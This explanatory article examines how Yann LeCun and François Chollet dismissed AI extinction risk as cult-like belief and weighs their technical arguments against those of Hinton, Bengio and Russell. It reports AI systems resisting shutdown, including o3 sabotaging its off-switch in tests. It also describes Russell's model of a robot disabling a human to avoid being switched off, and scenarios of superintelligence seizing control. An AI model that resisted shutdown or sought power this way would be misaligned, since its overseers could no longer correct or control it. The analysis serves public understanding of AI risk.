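# Industry AI Scientists Who Dismiss Extinction Risk as Apocalyptic Belief

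## Who are these scientists, and what fear did they dismiss?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. From 2023 on, several prominent AI researchers at large technology firms compared people who take this possibility seriously to cult members or followers of a doomsday prophecy. The best known is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work that underlies most of today's AI. Hinton and Bengio both think the danger is real, so an outsider cannot settle the matter by asking what the founders of the field believe.

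### The concern in its simplest form

Researchers who worry about extinction expect companies to build AI systems more capable than people at some point. The far end of that development is usually called superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Engineers train modern AI on data and examples rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they have no reliable way to control which goals it ends up pursuing. Researchers use the word "misalignment" when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). If a superintelligent system had goals that clashed with human ones, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and what happened to them would then depend on its goals.

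Death is one way this could end. The wider term "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts Hinton's example of a hypothetical AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that the people who gave the order wanted a better world to live in, and would rule that method out. More intelligence makes the system safer in this example, but Hinton still worries. He said the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", with human well-being second at best. Such a system works out intermediate steps, or subgoals. Staying in operation and taking charge of whatever stands in the way are useful subgoals for almost any task.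 In Hinton's view, even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people because that is how to get things done.

Bengio had set out a longer list of routes by May 2023, which DW summarised in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A malicious person could instruct an AI to do harm. The other routes require no malicious intent. A well-meaning person could describe a goal badly, and the system could misinterpret it. The system could find subgoals that serve its target but cause too much harm. In the longer term, something like natural selection among AIs could favour selfish behaviour, as it does among animals.

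Most public worry about AI is about harms other than extinction. The spring of 2023 was the first in which millions of people were using chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which companies train at large scale to predict text. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) described fears at the time that AI would spread misinformation and propaganda at scale and eliminate millions of white-collar jobs. He added that sceptics of extinction risk worried more about biased and incorrect answers. None of these harms requires a machine cleverer than a person, and humanity would survive all of them, so someone can believe in every one and still think extinction is a fantasy.

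Misuse is harder to separate from loss of control, because a person with a capable enough AI might cause a catastrophe on purpose, a route that Bengio included. The difference is that someone chooses the harm in misuse, while nobody chooses it in loss of control. The laureates disagree most sharply about loss of control. Hinton has voiced both fears, often in the same interview, so readers can easily confuse them.

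### Three laureates

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced on 27 March 2019 that the three had won the 2018 Turing Award for advances in theory and engineering that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A deep neural network has many layers of simple computing units, which loosely resemble brain cells and influence one another through weighted connections. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network can label a cat correctly, without programmers telling it how to recognise one. By the early 2000s few researchers still believed in this approach, and ACM (2019) credited the three with staying committed to it despite their colleagues' scepticism.

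In 1986 Hinton, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, showed that an algorithm called backpropagation lets a network discover its own internal representations of data. Most neural networks still learn that way. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in pictures. In the 1980s LeCun developed convolutional networks, which became the industry standard in computer vision, and was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits. Bengio's 2000 paper on representing word meanings as lists of numbers had a lasting influence on translation and question answering. His group also introduced a form of "attention", a technique now central to how AI systems process sequences such as sentences.

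They also know one another well. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs from the early 1990s. At the time of the award, LeCun and Bengio were jointly directing a research programme on learning in machines and brains that Hinton had founded. All three understand how neural networks learn, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain any of their views.

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 while remaining a professor at New York University (Smith, *The rise of Yann LeCun*, 2025). Writing a month later, Smith (2025) divides his twelve years at the company into five as founding director of its AI research lab and seven as chief AI scientist. LeCun announced his departure in November 2025. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build "world models", AI systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. Before launching,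 it began talks with investors at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. Anything LeCun has said about extinction in 2026 therefore comes from a startup founder, not a Meta employee.

LeCun's opinion did not change when he changed jobs. In June 2023 he called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). In May 2026 he described fears of extinction as "extremely destructive", in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That October he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In the interview, the "zero concerns" of her headline referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their makers' control, which LeCun blamed on bad design and poor oversight.

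He does, however, accept the premise behind the concern. In the same month that he called the threat ridiculous, he said there was "no question" that machines would one day outsmart people. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about whether people could keep such machines under control and how soon the problem will arise.

Hinton was a vice president at Google when he won the award. He left at the start of May 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly. He had long thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Fortune (2023) quoted him as having "suddenly switched" his views that spring, and he now thought the machines were very close to human intelligence and would go well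 beyond it.

Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, and in September 2026 he briefed US senators on AI's dangers. He has personally estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. Even at 20 percent, survival is four times as likely as extinction. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) used his estimate as the starting point for a survey of five experts.

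Bengio has spent his career as an academic in Montreal, where he built up Mila, which ACM in 2019 called the largest academic centre for deep learning research in the world. He too changed his mind. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had long minimised colleagues' warnings. He called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that he had believed what he needed to believe to go on doing work he loved. He could no longer hold that position after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022, because it showed that systems were much further advanced than he had assumed and no better understood. His account is good evidence about his own reasoning, but not about whether colleagues who never changed their minds, such as LeCun, have sound reasons.

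In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to the Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He and Hinton still campaign together, and both signed an open letter in October 2026, which Nichols (2026) covers in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

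### The Statement on AI Risk

The split among the three became public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk*. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list, above the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

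Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Bengio, had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in building the largest models, but few people at the leading labs had joined them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the new statement was deliberately short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies, and a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. He said many people in the field privately shared the worry, and he wanted to correct the impression among outsiders and even colleagues that only a handful did.

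The statement is strong evidence that many leading scientists thought extinction a serious enough possibility to deserve governments' attention. But it gave no probability, date or account of how the disaster would happen, so readers can't tell from a signature whether the signatory thought extinction likely or merely possible. Critics soon pointed out how awkward it was that some signatories were racing to build the technology they were warning about.

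Roose noted that LeCun had not signed the statement by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed, although executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had. LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" remark, which Fortune reported about two weeks later, leaves little doubt about why he didn't sign.

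### "Doomers" and effective altruists

The word "doomer" comes up constantly in the quarrel that followed. It means someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and it is usually hostile. Hendrycks was already using it in May 2023, when he denied that there were only a few doomers. By November 2026 it was common enough for Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, to call the head of Anthropic "Doomer Dario" in passing. People use the word loosely. By the strict definition, it does not fit Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction well below half.

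Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do so, and philanthropies close to the movement, such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), became major funders of work on AI risk. LeCun has treated the movement as the source of much of the alarm. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruists.

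A movement with its own donors, meetings and vocabulary is easier to compare to a religion than two computer scientists are. Hinton and Bengio say they changed their minds because AI was advancing faster than they had expected, and neither mentions converting to anyone's philosophy. LeCun won the same prize as they did and helped build the same technology. When he and other industry scientists likened the fear of extinction to a cult, did their scientific standing give the label credibility it had lacked when investors used it? And how did Hinton and Bengio, whose standing was at least as high, reply?

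## What exactly did they say, and about whom?

Two scientists at large technology firms are on record using the cult label: LeCun at Meta, and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. LeCun discussed extinction risk for more than three years, mostly without religious language. He called the fear of extinction ridiculous, accused some of the people who voiced it of scaremongering, and accused others of lobbying for their own companies. He used the word "cult" in a handful of remarks while he worked for Meta. He aimed those remarks at activists and their funders and, as far as the record shows, not at Hinton or Bengio.

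### The quarrel with Yudkowsky

In April 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone unless people learn how to control it before they build it. LeCun thought such talk was dangerously irresponsible. He compared it to "scaremongering about an asteroid" and told Yudkowsky that he was hurting people, including teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a senior employee of Facebook, which he said had contributed to a great deal of teenage depression.

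LeCun also argued that people could manage very capable machines, because corporations can do things that no single person can and societies keep them in check with corporate law. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the way that matters. He thought all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun one defender, but he wasn't sure that together they were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. If he is right, we can learn little from corporations about controlling a machine that can out-think everyone. The history of corporations is not wholly reassuring anyway, since the East India Company raised its own armies and conquered much of India.

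LeCun then wrote that becoming a scientist means learning methods that stop you from deluding yourself, and that "you learn that by doing a PhD", by getting research past an advisor and papers through peer review. Yudkowsky has no doctorate. The argument rested on scientific standing, so it could only work against someone who lacked it. Hinton and Bengio had the same training as LeCun and were still worried.

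In the same round of posts, LeCun wrote that until somebody had a "semi credible design" for such a system, people were "discussing the sex of angels". The phrase, an old joke about theologians who argue over unanswerable questions, is religious, but it makes the worriers look idle rather than fanatical. He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make these systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. He was therefore allowing that superintelligence could be dangerous, but assuming that developers would see the danger in time and all hold back, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

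### "Apocalyptic cult"

LeCun's language hardened that June, after the *Statement on AI Risk* had put extinction on front pages. At an AI day reported by Fortune (2023), he said that people imagined catastrophes because they had today's LLMs in mind. He agreed with them that LLMs were unsafe, but said LLMs were "not the future". The next day Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted his phrase "preposterously ridiculous" alongside a finding that nearly half of chief executives feared AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Many business leaders therefore disagreed with him, which makes it odd to describe the people who share this fear as a cult.

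The religious comparison appears in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from later in 2023. In the introduction, TIME reported that LeCun had dismissed existential fears as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult", but did not give the date, the occasion or the full sentence. He did not use the phrase "apocalyptic cult" in the interview itself. When the interviewer asked about "preposterous", he answered with an engineering argument about how airliners became safe.

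Two other phrases are attributed to LeCun. One describes AI doom as "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", and the other puts MIRI among "apocalyptic and survivalist cults". Neither has an established date or context, so they carry less weight here than the remarks that do. Both are broadly consistent with his other language. If the MIRI phrase is accurate, it is the only time he applied the word "cult" to a named organisation.

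The fullest version of his view comes from posts on X. A user called Angantýr had shared messages from the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Some members described months of grief or trouble sleeping and eating. Angantýr said he was not mocking these people, whom he considered victims of a "malicious ideology". LeCun and Chollet both responded. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* covers both responses but gives no date. Twitter became X in July 2023 and Chollet left Google in November 2024, so the posts fall between those months. TIME's "apocalyptic cult" and The Decoder's "apocalyptic cults" may therefore come from the same post or from two different ones.

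LeCun called the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" whose prophecies left people feeling helpless. He granted that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, since fear can focus effort on a solution. He wrote that people who understand technology look for technical solutions, or at least hope for them. Most others feel powerless, and some of them turn to politics and ask for regulation, or for something as drastic as less growth or a halt to progress. He also wrote that a "relatively small number of radicals" had "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and a strong influence on policymakers, and "that is why it has become necessary to oppose them".

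That last sentence gives his reason for fighting. In these posts, the word "cult" both described people sinking into despair and discredited a lobby that LeCun thought was winning. Evidence about the despair would have to come from psychology, and evidence about the lobby from funding records and the history of legislation. Neither would show whether AI could kill everyone, as LeCun concedes in his remark about fear.

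### Chollet's two cults

Chollet sometimes heard from people who were so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had given up long-term planning, including saving for retirement. He also heard from others who had stopped saving because they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, to arrive in the same period, after which everyone would live in "an Eden of abundance and bliss".

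Chollet concluded that "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" were similar eschatological cults, and that both drove normal people to completely crazy beliefs and behaviour. Eschatology is the part of a religion concerned with the end of the world and what comes after it. Singularitarians believe that AI will soon improve so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition, generally for the better. Chollet did not think a takeover by Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was worth worrying about. He said that people would still need a pension even if more general AI appeared in the coming years, and that today's AI still lacked intelligence and generality.

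Chollet's charge is more even-handed than LeCun's and easier to test. LeCun applied the label only to the side of a political dispute that wanted to restrain his industry. Chollet judged pessimists and optimists by the same standard, whether they expect AI to end ordinary life so soon that planning for old age is pointless. By that standard, some of the most enthusiastic people in the AI business belong to a cult. Hinton does not obviously belong to one, because someone who accepts his estimate of the risk still has good reason to save for retirement.

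The standard also has a weakness, because whether it is crazy to stop saving depends on whether the forecast is right. Chollet therefore needed his further claim that AI was still a long way from general intelligence. Without it, he had shown only that people were acting on their beliefs. His evidence was anecdotal, since he didn't say how many such people he had heard from.

On present evidence, only these two scientists at large firms used religious language to dismiss extinction risk, though several may have dismissed it. In a video conversation from the spring of 2023, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun and his old friend Andrew Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, both argued against the proposed pause in building the largest models. Ng later accused big companies of lying about the danger, but he did not work for one of them, and opposing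 a pause is a position on policy. Joëlle Pineau, who led LeCun's world-model project at Meta until 2025, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google are also mentioned in this connection, but it is not yet clear whether either went beyond rejecting the risk.

### From lobbyists to "medieval obscurantist"

LeCun also criticized the heads of rival companies. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". He said they were attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to benefit the firms being regulated. If they succeeded, he said, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he called a catastrophe. He complained too that talk of superintelligence distracted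 from present harms such as the exploitation of workers.

LeCun kept to this theme for years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thought people who wanted to keep AI systems locked away for security reasons were an obstacle to avoiding it. That May, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, he mocked Elon Musk with a list of reasons not to work for Musk's company xAI, including Musk's claim that AI will kill everyone. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he replied that this was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. These remarks are contemptuous but don't use religious language.

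Axios reported LeCun's 2026 phrase "extremely destructive" as a comment on extinction fears. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that he was describing chief executives who exaggerate how many jobs AI will eliminate. Someone can hold either view without the other, so the phrase is poor evidence of what he thought about extinction.

French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes LeCun's June talk with the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", meaning the free release of AI models for anyone to run and change. He compared this to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, which went on to bring mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He said anyone who would block AI because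 they thought it dangerous was "being a medieval obscurantist". He also thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people were fit to control the technology.

An obscurantist keeps knowledge from others. LeCun was comparing his opponents to an established church with the power to ban books, which is hard to reconcile with the image of an apocalyptic cult, a fringe group waiting for the end. In both comparisons, he is the defender of reason. The remark also wasn't specifically about extinction, because a person could want to restrict open models out of concern about cyberattacks alone. The phrase "safety priesthood" in the article's subtitle is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from LeCun.

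At VivaTech he also described people who believe that ever-larger LLMs will lead to superintelligence as "LLM pilled", saying they had taken the pill "and now they're hypnotized". He was accusing them of collective delusion, whether they welcome superintelligence or dread it. This is closer to Chollet's even-handedness than anything he wrote at Meta, although this time he didn't use the word "cult".

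In the October interview with Forlini, LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He said its followers inside AI labs suffered from "paranoia" that led them to make poor decisions, and that "apparently people are having mental issues". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, but LeCun didn't believe him. He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. LeCun said Amodei tried to distance himself from that organisation but was "totally into it" and "completely deluded". Later he called Amodei "crazy". The Next Web quoted the "completely deluded" remark in its headline the following day (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

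Amodei's family connection shows that he knows effective altruists well, but it doesn't show what he believes, let alone that he is wrong. In this interview, LeCun used the psychiatric terms toxicity, paranoia and delusion. Much like the cult label, these terms explain a belief by what is wrong with the believer.

### Sorting the targets

| When | Who and where | Words | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
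| April 2023 | LeCun, Twitter | "scaremongering about an asteroid" | Yudkowsky | The posts themselves |
| June 2023 | LeCun, to the press | "preposterously ridiculous" | The idea of a threat to humanity | Taylor |
| 2023 | LeCun, occasion unknown | "apocalyptic cult" | Existential fears in general | TIME |
| October 2023 | LeCun, public accusation | "fear-mongering" | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Tech Newsday |
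| July 2023 to November 2024 | LeCun, X | "apocalyptic cults" | Doomsayers and their donors | The Decoder |
| July 2023 to November 2024 | Chollet, X | Eschatological cults | Doomers and singularitarians | The Decoder |
| October 2024 | LeCun, Wall Street Journal | "complete B.S." | The idea of a threat to humanity | TechSpot |
| June 2026 | LeCun, VivaTech | "medieval obscurantist" | Those who would block open AI | French Tech Journal |
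| October 2026 | LeCun, Fortune | "super toxic", "completely deluded" | Effective altruism, Amodei | Forlini |

Yudkowsky is the person LeCun most clearly had in mind when he spoke of doomers. LeCun told TIME that "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" expect a superintelligent system with a slight mistake in it to seize control the moment someone turns it on. By using the plural, he made one man into a type and let the most extreme version of the argument stand in for the rest. He called this sudden jump to overwhelming power, known as a "hard takeoff", utterly impossible. But a person can reject a hard takeoff and still fear a slower route to extinction, in which people hand more and more control to machines they don't understand.

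LeCun's complaint about the donors and the effective altruists concerns their influence as an organised movement with money and access to governments. Readers can check parts of this complaint without taking a position on superintelligence. In his posts, he mostly describes ordinary frightened people, such as the PauseAI members, as victims whom others have misled. By October 2026 he was talking about employees of AI labs in a similar way, but with less sympathy.

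LeCun is least consistent about the company chiefs. In 2023 he accused Amodei of spreading fear to serve his own company's interests, and in 2026 he called him deluded. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warning, which a cynical lobbyist wouldn't. LeCun could answer that people often come to believe what benefits them, or that Amodei wants regulation for both reasons. LeCun would then have to show that the belief is false, because a sincere and correct warning can also benefit the person who gives it.

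### Did he ever call Hinton or Bengio cultists?

None of LeCun's documented statements does so. In April 2023, in a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton expected AI to kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter asking for a pause and had written about AI being used in ways catastrophic to society, and that Hinton had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered that Bengio was worried about disruption to political, economic and environmental systems. He said he didn't want to speak for Bengio but doubted that Bengio feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff. "Yuddite" combines Yudkowsky's name with "Luddite", the name for the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

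LeCun had some grounds for this reading in April, since Hinton's "not inconceivable" is much weaker than "likely" and Bengio's statement at the time did not mention extinction. The reading was no longer tenable by the end of May, because Hinton and Bengio had both signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

From then on LeCun described them as mistaken. He told TIME that Hinton thought LLMs were smarter than LeCun did, and was somewhat more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. In LeCun's account, Hinton had therefore realised "all of a sudden" that superintelligence was something to worry about, and had concluded that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. "I think that's just wrong," LeCun said. He named Hinton and Bengio as examples of researchers who could not imagine how to make such systems safe, and said he had thought about it for years.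 These remarks are condescending, but they express a disagreement between scientists about machines. He was still disagreeing with Hinton in May 2026, when he appeared on the Unsupervised Learning podcast in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), whose full title also refers to why Hinton is wrong.

TIME's introduction blurs the distinction by mentioning the "apocalyptic cult" remark and LeCun's clashes with his fellow laureates in the same sentence. A hurried reader could easily conclude that he had called them cultists. That mistake would be understandable, because LeCun's broader phrases cover anyone who takes the danger seriously, and he never explained why the same fear should be a technical error in Hinton and a cult belief in a PauseAI volunteer. He might say that a cult is defined by how people hold a belief and what they do about it. But then calling a group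 a cult doesn't show whether its belief is true, and LeCun still needed the technical argument he was having with Hinton.

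## What technical reasons did LeCun give, and how have they held up?

LeCun's technical case is older than the cult label. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece in *Scientific American*, then defended it on Facebook against Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. From then on LeCun gave four main reasons for confidence: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, engineers will make AI safe as they made jet travel safe, and safety can be built into a design he calls objective-driven AI.

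### The wish to dominate

LeCun and Zador wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence does not produce that drive, they said, "any more than horns do". Four years later LeCun told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that humans have it because they evolved that way. Orangutans are clever but not social, so in his view they have no desire to dominate.

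This is plausible as a claim about motives, since nobody needs to give a machine a desire for status. But most people who fear extinction don't expect machines to have one. They rely on instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals give a capable system the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources, which is also the argument behind Hinton's remarks about subgoals. Plans that prevent a shutdown score better than plans that allow one, unless something else in the system's objective penalizes them.

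The Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces began when a commenter named Elliot Olds described an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He said it would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful because both would help it make money.

Russell then reduced the argument to a toy model. A robot's only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some small probability *p* of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice however small *p* is, and the robot needs no hatred, fear or survival instinct to make it.

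LeCun replied that he understood this perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He listed five protections:

- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to preserve itself.
- Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective.
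- They would also keep a way of adding new terms when they saw bad behaviour they had not foreseen.
- Any machine, however intelligent, is physically vulnerable, much as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

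In the toy model, LeCun is right, because one extra term fixes the problem. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming a human, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. Zador, who was arguing on LeCun's side, then suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. A penalty for harming people would not stop the robot from building the forcefield. The designers need another term for that and for every other route to the same end, and they have to think of each route before the robot finds it. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write them all in, and that people had strong economic reasons to sell AI before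 it was safe enough.

LeCun answered that people correct objectives as they go along. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very smart but reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had seen bad effects and dealt with them.

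The Facebook case supports LeCun's claim that people can repair a bad objective, but not his claim that only the unbelievably stupid would install one. The repair also depended on the company keeping control of the system throughout. Bengio, who was acting as a kind of moderator, worried about what happens as that control weakens. He wrote that smarter agents find it easier to exploit a gap between their objective and the common good, and that each gap does more damage, which leaves less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to risk everyone's lives on the remainder.

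LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired drives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. But an orangutan has little to gain from trying, and instrumental convergence is a claim about systems capable enough to benefit from power. Orangutans better illustrate what it is like to live alongside such a system. They are critically endangered, largely because people who had no particular wish to dominate them cleared their forests for other purposes.

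In 2019 LeCun could also fairly say that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without pursuing any objective in the world. That is no longer true of the agents that companies now deploy, which choose long sequences of actions by themselves. *Instrumental Convergence*, a secondary summary of the research, lists several recent models that resisted shutdown, including OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged the mechanism for switching it off. This shows that a model can interfere with its own shutdown even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It doesn't show by itself that the model did so to finish a task, or that a more capable model would do it outside a test. Still, LeCun's point about dominance no longer gives much reassurance, and his case now depends on the safeguards.

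### LLMs as a dead end

LeCun also thinks that the systems people are frightened of are the wrong kind to be frightened of. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT that July, called such models "doomed" and listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things they were not good at. He gave a mathematical reason. If *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

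$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. A month earlier, he had predicted that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years in favour of better algorithms, according to Kahn (2023) in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*.

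That forecast was wrong. More than three years later, developers have not abandoned LLMs, which are at the core of the most capable AI systems, and mathematics has become one of their great strengths. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list earlier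 AI successes: the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other results in October.

The proof also shows the problem with LeCun's formula, which assumes that every token carries the same risk of error and that mistakes are permanent. Neither has to be true. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a proof-checker rejects faulty steps, so errors need not accumulate. Without correction, even a one-in-a-million chance of error per line would leave all 17 million lines correct only about once in 24 million attempts.

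Sceptics have raised two objections to the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the model for months, and says that AI could not have done it alone. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give humans insight, which this one does not. These objections matter for how independent the systems are and for what mathematicians want from a proof, but neither supports the 2023 claim that LLMs are bad at mathematics.

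LeCun has since conceded quite a lot. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published in *Dædalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun calls these "no longer pure LLMs" and regards the method as a very primitive form of the search he thinks intelligence requires. He also accepts that when the outputs are programs or proofs, a system can check them and rate itself. Developers got these results by building on LLMs, which counts against his forecast even if his theory arguably holds because he called only pure LLMs doomed.

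According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun went further in Seoul in October 2026, saying that today's AI merely reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In his MIT slides, he had described LLMs as "not controllable" and said that nobody could make them non-toxic, so he has become more confident that they can be controlled.

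LeCun has not changed his mind about the physical world. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence has to be grounded in reality, and that text alone does not provide that grounding. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains endless details that no one could predict. LeCun says a system should instead learn an abstract description that leaves those details out, and make its predictions at that level. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule.

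His own programme has made progress along these lines. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the abstract of a paper on V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data. It scored 77.3 percent on a test of recognising motion and beat earlier systems at anticipating what a person would do next. Connecting it to an LLM also produced leading results, which suggests that the two approaches may end up combined rather than one replacing the other.

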